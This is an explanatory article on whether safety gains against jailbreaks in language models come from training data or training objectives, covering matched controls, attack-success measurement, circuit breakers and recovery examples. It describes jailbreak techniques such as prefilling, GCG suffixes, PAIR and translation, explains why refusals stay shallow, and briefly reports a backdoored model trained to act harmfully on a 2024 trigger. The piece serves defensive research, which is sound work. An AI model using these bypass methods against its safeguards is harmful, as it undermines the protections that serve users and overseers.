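# Does the Data or the Training Objective Make Language Models Safer? Matched Controls in Safety Training

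## What a safety training run changes and what a matched control holds fixed

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Developers first pretrain it on an enormous body of text. The pretrained model will continue almost any text, including a request for help with a crime. Developers then train it further, which is called fine-tuning, to turn it into an assistant. The safety part of fine-tuning is meant to make the assistant decline requests that would help somebody do serious harm while still answering others.

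People have found many ways around those refusals, and researchers keep proposing training methods to make them more robust. These methods usually combine new safety examples with a new training objective (or loss), the quantity that training minimises, which determines what the model learns from each example. If the resulting model withstands attacks better, the improvement may come from the examples, the objective, or the combination of the two. Researchers can largely distinguish these explanations by training a matched-data control, a second model trained from the same starting point on the same examples but with an ordinary objective.

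### How developers train a model to refuse

The plainest objective is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Each example is a prompt $x$ with a good response $y$, and training raises the probability that the model $\pi$ gives to that response, token by token:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\mathbb{E}\,[\log \pi(y \mid x)]$$

*Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical supervised fine-tuning (SFT) run at Meta. The team collected 27,540 annotated examples, trained on them twice, and computed the loss only on the answer tokens, so that the model learned to write answers rather than imitate users. Refusal training is SFT on harmful requests paired with refusals, so it changes the examples but keeps the same loss. Meta's annotators wrote prompts they expected to draw out unsafe behaviour, then wrote the safe responses themselves.

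Preference training needs two responses to each prompt, a preferred one $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) works on these pairs directly. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, give its loss as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\,\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_c) - \Delta(y_r)]\big)\big], \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

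where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the starting model, $\Delta(y)$ is the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of a response, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. The loss falls as the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one. Reinforcement learning from preferences takes a longer route. Developers first train a separate reward model on the pairs, so that it can score any response. The language model then writes its own responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) shifts probability towards the high scorers. Under PPO, then, a model trains partly on text that no dataset contained.

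### Measuring attacks and refusals

A jailbreak attack tries to get a forbidden answer by altering the wording of the request or the settings of the system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, mention suffixes that tell the model to open with agreement, and requests rewritten in Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits. A judge (a person, a list of refusal phrases, or another language model) decides whether the reply counts as a success. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that the model fulfils, so lower is safer. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) computes it as

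$$\text{ASR} = \frac{N_{\text{violating}}}{N_{\text{evaluated}}}$$

and reads it together with the rate of unsafe replies to the same requests without any attack, since some models answer them anyway.

The measured attack success rate depends heavily on the judge. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tried eight attacks on three open models. Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, but only 2.7% of the time when a Qwen3 model graded the replies for refusal, specificity and convincingness. Many of the replies had merely translated the request back into English. The rate also depends on the number of attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, at least one of $K$ succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$, so a 1% chance per attempt becomes about 60%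 over 90 attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues liken a comparison across unequal attempt counts to a medical trial that compares two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under standard care. The judge, the number of attempts and the generation settings therefore have to be identical for every model in the comparison.

Even an identical judge can mislead. Suppose that it catches a share TPR of the true successes and wrongly flags a share FPR of the failures. Chouldechova and colleagues show that a model with true success rate $\alpha$ then has an expected measured rate of

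$$\mathbb{E}[\text{ASR}] = \text{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

If the judge's true positive rate (TPR) and false positive rate (FPR) are the same for all the models, every measured difference between two models shrinks by the same factor, TPR − FPR, so the proportions between differences are preserved. If the rates vary between models, neither the differences nor their proportions are reliable. In one example, two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but the measured rates average 46% and 60%. This is a real concern when one training method produces a model that refuses politely and another produces one that breaks off into gibberish.

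A model could also reach an ASR of zero by refusing everything, so evaluations usually check for over-refusal, which is refusing harmless requests. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) measured over-refusal in 21 open models alongside harmful compliance, the share of toxic prompts that draw unsafe content. On one benchmark, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of benign prompts and complied with 0.30% of toxic ones, while DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% and complied with 29.71%. Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). By contrast, *Blind Refusal* (2026) cites earlier work that found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety score and over-refusal across 32 frontier systems. Different models and test sets may explain the disagreement. ASR is insufficient on its own in either case, because a low ASR may come with many needless refusals if the correlation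 is strong, and ASR doesn't indicate how many there are if there is no correlation.

### Everything that moves at once

Changing only the training examples can substantially affect a model's safety. Touvron and colleagues trained six versions of Llama 2 with the same recipe and the same 0.9 million or so helpfulness examples, but varied the share of 0.1 million safety examples they added from 0% to 100%. Mean safety scores rose with the amount of safety data, while helpfulness scores held steady. False refusals also rose, but stayed rare on ordinary prompts (about 0.05% with all the safety data). They were far more common on 210 harmless prompts that the team had written to look dangerous.

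In *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024) propose training that pushes a model's internal activations on harmful text away from their original values. They describe datasets and loss functions as the method's two major components. The data include a set of harmful texts and a second set of ordinary conversations, borderline but harmless requests and, for Llama 3, extra refusals. They chose the settings by testing against a validation set of attacks. The average attack success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 38.1% to 3.8%. The 38.1% is for the model as Meta released it, without the new examples, extra training or tuning, so the 34-point drop measures the combined effect of all three.

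A model trained with a new method may differ from its comparison model in the prompts, the responses, the amount of data, the objective, the starting model, the computing power, and how much its developers tuned the method. The difference in tuning is easy to overlook. People tune their own method until it works and often run the baseline at its default settings.

### Splitting the reported gain

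With a matched-data control in hand, the reported gain splits into two parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{ASR}_{\text{start}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{control}}}_{\text{data effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{ASR}_{\text{control}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{new}}}_{\text{objective effect}} \;=\; \text{ASR}_{\text{start}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{new}}$$

Suppose the starting model has an attack success rate (ASR) of 60%. The new method lowers it to 10%, a gain of 50 points. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same examples lowers it to 20%. The data then accounts for 40 points, or four fifths of the gain, and the new objective accounts for the other 10.

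Suppose, though, that the new model refuses 5% of harmless requests and the control refuses 25%. Part of the control's low ASR comes from refusing more of everything. Somebody retunes the control, say by stopping its training earlier, until it also refuses 5% of harmless requests, and its ASR goes up to 40%. The data effect is now 20 points and the objective effect 30. The examples and the two objectives are exactly what they were, and yet the data's share has dropped from 80% to 40%. (Mixing more harmless prompts into the control's training would also cut its over-refusal, but then the new method should get those prompts too, or the data no longer match.)

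The share of a safety gain attributed to the data or the objective can fall below 0% or exceed 100%. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared refusal training with a version that also perturbs the model's input embeddings and internal activations during training to provoke harmful answers. One test attack was PAIR, in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the request. Refusal training raised PAIR's success rate on Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 8.9% to 14.3%, and the new method lowered it to 3.3%. Counting a drop in attack success as a gain, the data effect is −5.4 percentage points and the objective effect is 11.0 points, or 196% of the total gain, so percentage points are the better unit in such cases.

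### Why there may be no single share "due to data"

The formula adds the data first and the objective second. Nothing forces that order. A two-by-two design trains a model for each combination of old or new data with old or new objective. Continuing the invented example, with ASR in each cell:

| | Old objective | New objective |
|---|---|---|
| Old data | 60% | 25% |
| New data | 20% | 10% |

If we go through the lower left cell, the new data take off 40 points and the new objective takes off another 10. If we go through the upper right cell, the objective takes off 35 points and the data take off another 15. The data therefore account for 80% of the 50-point gain by one route and 30% by the other. Statisticians call this an interaction, meaning that the effect of one change depends on whether the other has already been made. Here the two effects largely overlap, so whichever change is made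 first accounts for most of the gain.

Interactions do occur in practice. In *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, Sengupta (2026) tested five changes to the design and training of small language models. The experiments covered pretraining and were unrelated to safety. One change, a gate on the attention layers, cut prediction loss by 0.019 when added alone to the baseline, but its average effect across 16 combinations with the other changes was indistinguishable from noise.

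Ivison and colleagues trained a 13-billion-parameter model on each of five preference datasets, once with DPO and once with PPO. They scored its safety on tests of toxic output and refusal, with no jailbreaks, where a higher score is safer. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where volunteers vote between two models' answers, PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3, a difference of 12.1 points. On HH-RLHF, a dataset of human judgements about helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO scored 92.8 and DPO 93.4, a difference of −0.6. The datasets also differed in size, with the Chatbot Arena set only a third as large as HH-RLHF. PPO scored an average of 2.3 points higher than DPO across all five datasets, but slightly lower on average when Chatbot Arena is excluded. PPO did much less damage than DPO with data that made the model less safe, and otherwise the choice of algorithm made little difference.

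A matched-data control is still useful when the data and the objective interact, but for a narrower question. Someone who already has the new examples and is deciding whether to use the new loss needs the difference between the two cells in the lower row, which is the objective effect defined above. Measuring how much the examples matter in general takes all four cells. The upper right cell may be impossible to fill, because a loss that requires harmful responses cannot run on an old dataset that contains only refusals.

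### Grades of control

Comparisons differ in how much they hold fixed. From weakest to strongest:

| Comparison | Held fixed | Still mixed up with the objective |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model only | Starting model | Prompts, responses, amount of data, compute, tuning |
| Safety data of similar size but different content | Starting model, rough amount of data | Content of the prompts and responses, compute, tuning |
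| Same data, ordinary objective (matched-data control) | Starting model, prompts, responses, amount of data | Compute, tuning, luck of a single run |
| Same data, ordinary objective, with equal tuning, equal compute and several seeds | All of the above | Little beyond the choice of ordinary objective |

In their main results on Llama 3, Zou and colleagues compare their method with the untouched model. On Mistral-7B, they also compare it with a model that another team adversarially trained. This second comparison is useful for anyone choosing a defence, but the two models differ in data as well as method.

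Matching datasets only by size is a weak control. When Ivison and colleagues used DPO on several datasets, the model scored 89.5 on safety after training on 19,465 examples with preferences from GPT-4, but 67.3 after training on 20,465 examples from Chatbot Arena. An objective with no effect could therefore look very good or very bad against such a control.

*Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* (2024) includes a same-data control. During training, the new method removes from the model's activations a feature that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, so the model has to learn to refuse without it. The baseline, called refusal training, uses the same refusal dataset but does not remove the feature. Both models train on 5,000 harmful requests, 5,000 harmless ones and 150 that only look risky, so the quality of the data cannot explain a difference between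 them.

Two runs matched on data can still differ in tuning, compute and seeds. A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples, and runs that differ only in their seed produce somewhat different models. Sheshadri and colleagues ran three seeds and reported how often each model complied with benign requests, which is more than a bare matched-data control requires. Their new method also used nine times as many passes through the network as refusal training, because it has to search for the perturbations. It is debatable whether this makes the comparison unfair. Giving refusal training nine times the passes would mean repeating the same examples, which might make the model worse. The best option is probably to report the control both with equal steps and with equal compute.

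Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) provide a good example of equal tuning from outside safety. In *RL's Razor*, they asked whether reinforcement learning makes a model forget less of its old abilities than SFT does. They trained dozens of models with each method under different settings, then compared the best available trade-offs between learning the new task and keeping the old abilities. Comparing trade-offs between ASR and over-refusal in the same way would fix the problem in the invented example, where a badly tuned control made the data effect look twice as large as it was at equal over-refusal.

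### When the data cannot match exactly

Circuit breakers train on harmful responses. A matched control can't simply use SFT on the same data, because that would teach the model to produce those responses. The control could instead pair the harmful requests with refusals and discard the harmful responses, but it would then train on less information than the new method. (Even this control is harder to build for models that already refuse well, because Zou and colleagues recommend deleting the harmful requests for those models and keeping only the responses.) The control could also use the harmful responses as the rejected halves of DPO pairs, or add a term to SFT that lowers their probability. Sheshadri and colleagues took the last approach. Each of their examples has a prompt, a harmful reply and a harmless reply, and their refusal training has a "toward" term for the harmless reply and an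 "away" term for the harmful one. This control is stronger than plain SFT, and a gain over it shows something different from a gain over plain SFT, so a comparison with an "ordinary objective" should always name the objective.

Reinforcement learning raises a different difficulty because the model generates its own examples as it trains. Ivison and colleagues say that DPO and PPO had exactly the same data, but clarify in a footnote that they mean the same labelled data, since PPO also trains on its own generations. A researcher could count those generations as part of the objective, or save them and train the control on them too. This choice can determine the result of the comparison. When Shenfeld and colleagues ran SFT on the outputs of a model already trained with reinforcement learning, it did as well as reinforcement learning on their measure of learning against forgetting. A programmer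 could also rewrite some losses as the ordinary loss on additional examples, so whether these losses change the data or the objective is partly a matter of convention.

### When a gain survives

A gain survives the control if the new method's attack success rate (ASR) is lower than the matched-data control's by more than run-to-run variation, at similar over-refusal. The size of the data effect doesn't matter. If the new data lowers ASR by 40 points and the new objective lowers it by another 5, the 5-point gain survives as long as it exceeds run-to-run variation and over-refusal stays similar. A 15-point gain from the objective does not survive if the new model also refuses three times as many harmless requests as the control.

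Run-to-run variation has to come from repeated runs. Sengupta trained every configuration with two seeds and found that differences of a few thousandths in loss were real, where an estimate from single runs had put them down to noise. In safety papers the error is more likely to go the other way. Take the invented control at 20% and the new method at 10%, with one training run each and 100 test requests. Treating the two results as independent samples, the standard error of the difference is

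$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{100} + \frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 points, so the gap of 10 points is only two standard errors wide. That counts nothing but the luck of which requests were in the test. Variation between seeds comes on top, and a paper with a single run per method gives no estimate of it.

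## Three views of where robustness gains come from

Researchers disagree about why a new training method makes a language model harder to jailbreak. Some attribute the gain mostly to the training examples (the data view). Others attribute it to the loss (the objective view), because they think a model that merely imitates refusals learns little more than how to begin one. Sceptics think the published experiments are too noisy to settle the question. Most of the support for the data view comes from older areas of machine learning, where several teams reran many of a field's methods under the same conditions.

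### The data does most of the work

Peer reviewers reward technical novelty, so authors have a reason to credit a gain to a new idea even when it came from something else. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) lists data preparation and hyperparameter tuning (choosing the settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) among the usual real sources. It cites Melis and colleagues, who found that a series of published improvements came from better tuning, though their inventors had credited better network designs. With equal tuning, a nearly unmodified LSTM, a design from 1997, topped the leaderboard.

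The largest test of this suspicion came from domain generalisation, the problem of training an image classifier on, say, photographs and paintings so that it also works on cartoons. The ordinary objective there is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which pools all the training examples and minimises the average error:

$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a case of empirical risk minimisation (ERM), with the negative log-probability of the response as the error $\ell$. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) compared ERM with eight specialised methods on seven datasets, trying 20 random hyperparameter settings for each method and test domain. They ran the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total. ERM averaged 67.0% accuracy on unseen domains, compared with 67.2% for the best specialised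 method and 65.5% for the worst. They also tried two other rules for choosing hyperparameters, and no method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of the three rules.

This is a large matched-data control, and the specialised objectives showed no clear advantage over ERM. But the result doesn't quite show that the gains came from data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that their ERM did so well partly because of data, through heavy augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes to the training images) and, on one dataset, more images, but also because of a bigger network and careful tuning.

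One of their results even favours the objective view, though only when the hyperparameters are chosen using the test domain. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) is a loss introduced together with Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which the relation between image and label changes from domain to domain. On that dataset, IRM scored 51.8% and ERM 52.0% with hyperparameters chosen using the training domains. With hyperparameters chosen using the test domain, IRM scored 70.2% and ERM 58.5%.

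Several groups have replied since. *SWAD* (2021) averages a network's weights during training, without changing the loss, and significantly beats plain ERM on unseen domains. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) argues that the problem is how people combine losses, because adding a penalty can make the network worse at the basic task, which harms it on every domain. It proposes minimising the penalty only where the ordinary error is already as low as training can get it. *ERM++* (2023) instead tunes the baseline harder. *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* (2025) cites the *ERM++* finding that the tuned baseline beat all recent methods on the same benchmark, then proves that pooled ERM is suboptimal in some settings. The better method in that proof uses information about which domain an example came from, which is arguably extra data.

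The most recent rerun covers networks that combine signals such as video and sound. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, trained 7,402 networks and concluded that eight specialised methods improve only marginally on ERM. Their results look better than that for MOOSA, a method that adds self-supervised puzzles to the loss. Its mean accuracy was higher than ERM's in all ten of their comparisons with several training domains, by between 1.0 and 8.3 points. The biggest gap was in diagnosing motor faults, where MOOSA scored 78.2% and ERM 69.9%. Other methods were less consistent. For example, MBCD did very well on kitchen videos but came last on motor faults, behind ERM.

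Metric learning has a similar history. It trains a network to place similar images close together, so that a search with one photograph of a heron finds the other herons. The contrastive loss, from 2006, pulls pairs from the same class together and pushes other pairs apart, and many later papers reported more than doubling its accuracy. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) found that most authors had copied a low score for it from earlier papers. Some of those scores seem to go back to a 2016 implementation that used a tiny fraction of the available pairs. Some newer methods also started from a better pretrained network, and most papers reported the best test-set accuracy reached during training.

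Musgrave and colleagues gave each loss 50 rounds of automated tuning and ten final runs. On photographs of birds, the 2006 loss found a correct nearest neighbour 68.1% of the time, the best score of the 14 entries. On cars it scored 81.8% against 85.5% for the best newer loss, and on online products 73.1% against 76.2%. Those two gaps are several times wider than the confidence intervals, so the newer losses do improve results on two of the three datasets, but by far less than a doubling. *Do Different Deep Metric Learning Losses Lead to Similar Learned Features?* (2022) also describes the losses as performing mostly alike under equal conditions. *Realigned Softmax Warping for Deep Metric Learning* (2024) reruns a few newer losses ten times each and leaves a recheck of all the recent ones to others.

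### Extra images and adversarial attacks

In the precedents so far, new objectives added less than their inventors thought. The best evidence that data adds a lot comes from robust image classification, which is also the closest analogue to jailbreaking because it has an attacker. The attacker makes small changes to an image so that the network misclassifies it. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly under attack, so a higher value is safer.

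There is even a theorem. In a simplified problem, each example is a list of $d$ numbers scattered around $+\mu$ for one class and $-\mu$ for the other, and the attacker may shift every number by up to $\epsilon$. Suppose that $n_0$ labelled examples are enough to do reasonably well without an attacker. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning rule whatsoever does much better than guessing under attack if it has fewer than

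$$n_0 \cdot \frac{\epsilon^2\sqrt{d/n_0}}{8\log d}$$

examples, which can be far more than $n_0$ when $d$ is large. With enough examples, a plain average of them (each multiplied by its label, +1 or −1) gives a robust classifier. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, proved that the additional examples don't need human labels. In this toy problem the data view is simply correct. No loss can make up for missing examples, and given the examples no special loss is necessary.

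Carmon and colleagues then tried real images. They trained an ordinary classifier on the 50,000 labelled photographs of a dataset called CIFAR-10 and used it to label 500,000 more. A second network trained on all 550,000 with a robust loss, which adds to the ordinary loss a penalty for any change in the prediction under the worst small alteration $x'$ of the image:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{standard}} + \beta \max_{x'} D_{\text{KL}}\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid x')\big)$$

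$D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are. The model trained with the new images had a robust accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for an earlier model trained with the same kind of loss on only the original images. Carmon and colleagues attribute the 7-point gain to the new images. On photographs of house numbers, extra images without labels raised robust accuracy from 75.3% to 86.0%, and including their true labels added only another 0.4 points.

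Later work supports the same view. In *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), increasing the number of extra images from 200,000 to 500,000 added 1.83 points. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (2021) reproduces the top of a leaderboard. On that leaderboard, one team's largest network scored 57.14% without external data and 65.87% with it. The five best entries without external data were only 3.4 points apart, although they differed in both method and network.

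That leaderboard, RobustBench, has a column for extra data. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, say they highlight entries that use extra data because it gives "a clear advantage", both with and without an attack. But the column doesn't capture all added data. *Initial Query*, a page on Nicholas Carlini's website, has a later copy of the table in which the top two entries each used 50 million additional synthetic images. Both have a cross under "extra data", and only a note beside each entry mentions the images.

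Carmon and colleagues also trained a network on the same 550,000 images with the ordinary loss, and the result weakens the case for the data view. The network was the most accurate of all their CIFAR-10 models on unaltered images, at 96.4%, but its robust accuracy was 0%.

| Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Ordinary loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 labelled images | not robust | 55.4% |
| The same plus 500,000 unlabelled images | 0% | 62.5% |

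If the data is changed first, as in the definition of the data effect, the new images account for none of the improvement and the loss accounts for all 62.5 points. If the loss is changed first, the images account for 7 points. The extra images therefore helped a lot against attacks, but only when training already used the right loss.

The data view therefore needs language models to differ from image classifiers in this respect, and they probably do. In the experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, refusal training without any adversary lowered the success rate of GCG, an attack that uses the model's gradients to find a harmful suffix, from 19.7% to 3.9% on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. An ordinary loss gets nowhere near that against the corresponding attacks on images. (The "away" term in their refusal training makes it a bit more than imitation.)

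### Imitating refusals changes only the surface

The case for the objective begins with what SFT on refusals actually measures. Its loss is a sum with one term per token:

$$-\log \pi(y \mid x) = -\sum_{t} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the response before token $t$. If every response to a harmful request in the training set is a refusal, then every $y_{<t}$ is the beginning of a refusal. No term depends on what the model would write after "Sure, here are the steps". Training may still change that continuation, since the same weights produce it, but nothing in the loss requires it to. An attacker who can get the model past its first few words may find the earlier behaviour more or less intact. In a prefilling attack, the attacker writes those words for it. Zou and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, as released, complied with 12.4% of harmful requests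 when they simply asked, and with 84.9% under prefilling.

Zou and colleagues base their argument on the model's internal states. Refusal training and adversarial training supervise outputs, so they teach the model to enter a refusal state but leave intact the states that produce harmful text. An attack only has to bypass the refusal to reach them. Adversarial training blocks the attacks that developers thought of, but it often fails on new ones and tends to make the model less capable. Whatever the attack, the model has to pass through the harmful states to write harmful text, so training that disrupts those states should also work against attacks that nobody has invented yet. Developers would need to collect examples of the outputs they want to prevent, which is much easier than anticipating every prompt. A long answer also takes many steps, and each step is another chance to interrupt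 it.

This view depends on the assumption that the harmful states don't depend on the attack, which is a plausible but empirical claim about the network. If quite different activation patterns can produce the same harmful text, training could remove the pattern that appeared in the examples and leave the others for an attacker to find.

Sheshadri and colleagues start from a related worry, that fine-tuning suppresses abilities without removing them. They cite Jain and colleagues, who compared fine-tuning to a "wrapper" around a stable set of underlying abilities. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues, who trained a model to behave harmfully whenever the prompt indicated that the year was 2024. Adversarial training should have removed this behaviour but could strengthen it instead. When developers train on prompts, they can only target failures that a known prompt brings out.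 Sheshadri and colleagues avoid this limit by perturbing the activations directly, which can switch on a harmful behaviour without the prompt that triggers it.

Their method changes the internal conditions under which the model produces text but still scores the text, whereas circuit breakers score the model's activations. The two papers agree that imitation is too shallow, but because their remedies differ, evidence for one isn't automatically evidence for the other.

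Both teams also think data matters. Zou and colleagues write that the quality of a circuit breaker depends largely on how precisely the examples elicit the harmful states. Sheshadri and colleagues attribute some of the earlier progress against jailbreaks to better data.

As the argument from the sum over tokens shows, a loss on complete refusals ignores what happens after a harmful opening. A defender of the data view can reasonably reply that a developer could fix this without changing the loss, by adding responses that begin harmfully and then break off into a refusal. The missing openings would then be among the $y_{<t}$, and the ordinary loss would cover them. The wrapper argument is harder to answer this way because it concerns behaviours for which nobody has the right prompt to put in the dataset.

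### The experiments cannot tell

Sceptics argue that safety papers measure small differences with poor instruments, and that the same problem has misled researchers in other fields. This argument doesn't require a theory of what happens inside the model.

Weak attacks are the most serious of these problems. An attack can fail because the model is robust or because the attack is weak. Croce and colleagues describe an image classifier whose developers reported 52.4% robust accuracy. RobustBench's standard set of attacks cut this to 18.5%, and rerunning one of those attacks from 30 random starting points cut it to 7.4%. Weak attacks may not affect a new method and its control equally. Many attacks follow the model's gradients, and a training method can make the gradients useless without making the model any safer. The control, whose gradients are intact, then looks worse by comparison than it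 is. RobustBench excludes classifiers with zero gradients for this reason. A loss that rearranges a language model's activations might conceivably have a similar effect.

Attack strength and grading also vary from paper to paper. Zou and colleagues and Sheshadri and colleagues both tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct as Meta released it, with attacks of the same kinds:

| Attack success rate on the released model | Zou and colleagues | Sheshadri and colleagues |
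|---|---|---|
| No attack | 12.4% | 8.6% |
| PAIR | 18.7% | 8.9% |
| GCG | 44.5% | 19.7% |
| Prefilling | 84.9% | 48.8% |

They used different requests and graders, so the results don't contradict each other, but they differ by as much as 36 points for the same model. Anyone who compares a baseline from one paper with a new method in another could easily find an "improvement" of that size without any change in training. Grading can also distort comparisons within a paper. Sheshadri and colleagues estimate from reading the replies that, in some cases, most of the successes their automatic grader counted may be false. Such errors matter most when both models have rates of a few per cent, as they do with the better methods.

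Some reported gains may also come from the choice of random seed. Most of the metric-learning papers that Musgrave and colleagues examined gave no confidence intervals, although the improvements they claimed were often a few points. A method can also win by luck in the random search for hyperparameters, and rerunning only the winning settings with new seeds doesn't reveal this, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz repeated their own study from scratch.

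Tuning also complicates the comparison. Zou and colleagues chose their settings using validation attacks from HarmBench, the benchmark on which they then tested, and an untuned control wouldn't have had the same help. This can matter a lot, since IRM went from a tie with ERM to a lead of almost 12 points when the test domain guided the tuning. A sceptic can accept that circuit breakers beat the baselines in the 2024 paper and still doubt that the loss itself explains the gain. It may instead come from hyperparameters that happen to work well and carry over from one model to another.

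Running more ablations (removing one component at a time) would help, but Lipton and Steinhardt caution that ablation is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding a method, and that it can require more computing power than a team has. The sceptics' argument is strong against a gap of 5 points but weak against one of 50, so it has to be made separately for each result. Bad luck and poor tuning could not plausibly explain a rise in robust accuracy from 0% to 62.5%, for example.

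### Where the views part

The data view predicts that plain refusal training on the same prompts will close nearly all of the gap, while the objective view predicts that a sizeable part will remain, especially under attacks such as prefilling that get past the opening of the response. The definition of "plain" matters because refusal training might close the gap only once it has a term that lowers the probability of harmful replies. Each side could then claim the result, because the harmful replies are data and the term changes the loss.

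The three views differ on whether any remaining advantage should hold on unseen attacks. Zou and colleagues argue that disrupting harmful states works regardless of the attack, so their loss should keep its advantage when the attack changes. If the advantage comes from tuning, it should shrink as the attacks become less like those used to choose the hyperparameters. A test of this needs attacks that were used in neither training nor tuning. The test is harder if the new attacks also request new kinds of harm, and on the data view both models should then get worse together.

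Noise in the remaining difference between the new method and its control is a problem for the data view as much as for the objective view, because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference. Suppose the control has a true attack success rate of 15% and the new method has one of 10%. For that gap to be two standard errors wide, each model must be tested on about 350 independent requests, before any allowance for variation between seeds. A tie on 100 requests is compatible with the new loss preventing a third of the successful attacks.

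## Does refusing partway through a response need a new loss or only new examples?

Released chat models usually refuse in their first few words or not at all. Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Refuse Whenever You Feel Unsafe*, tested two Llama 3 models on 800 queries from six kinds of jailbreak. The 8-billion-parameter model refused within its first five tokens 478 times, and the 70-billion-parameter model 441 times. Each model refused later than that only twice. Developers who want models to refuse partway through a response could add training examples of this or change the loss.

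### Why refusals sit at the start

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training takes a shortcut by mainly changing the first few words of a response. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize" on 96.1% of the 330 harmful instructions in the HEx-PHI benchmark. When they started the responses of the pretrained model, which had no safety training, with "I apologize, but I cannot", its rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1%. The model had learned in pretraining that text beginning with an apology usually goes on to decline, so safety training can get most of its effect by making a few opening words more likely. This seems to be roughly what happens, because the chat model's predictions on harmful answers differ from the pretrained model's mainly over the first few tokens.

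The loss in SFT on refusals doesn't cover what follows a harmful opening, and the usual training methods rarely cover it either. Human annotators don't naturally write responses that start explaining a crime and then refuse. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so it is rarely penalized for what comes next. When Qi and colleagues prefilled five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat completed it 42.1% of the time, compared with 57.0% when they prefilled 40 tokens.

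### Recovery examples under the ordinary loss

Their remedy keeps the SFT loss and adds what they call safety recovery examples. Each one has a harmful request $x$, a harmful response $h$ and a refusal $r$. The model sees the request and the first $k$ tokens of the harmful response, and training raises the probability of the refusal from there. The result reads like a set of instructions that breaks off mid-sentence into an apology. The full loss is

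$$\mathcal{L} = -\alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(r \mid x, h_{\le k})\big] - (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y' \mid x')\big]$$

where the second term trains on harmless requests $x'$ with the model's own earlier answers $y'$, so that it stays useful, and $\alpha$ is 0.2. Half the time $k$ is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100. Both terms are plain SFT. The harmful tokens appear only as context, so the model doesn't learn to write them.

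Qi and colleagues trained on just 256 of these triples for ten passes. The refusals came from Llama-2-7B-Chat itself and the harmful responses from a jailbroken copy.

| Attack success rate on Llama-2-7B-Chat | Untouched model | After recovery examples |
|---|---|---|
| Prefilling, 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| Prefilling, 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, HEx-PHI requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| GCG, AdvBench requests | 65.6% | 19.0% |
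| Worst response over many generation settings, HEx-PHI | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The model's win rate on ordinary instructions slipped from 51.8% to 49.5%. That is a fair check on general usefulness but a poor test of over-refusal. (They also propose a constrained loss, but its purpose is to protect a safe model from later fine-tuning.)

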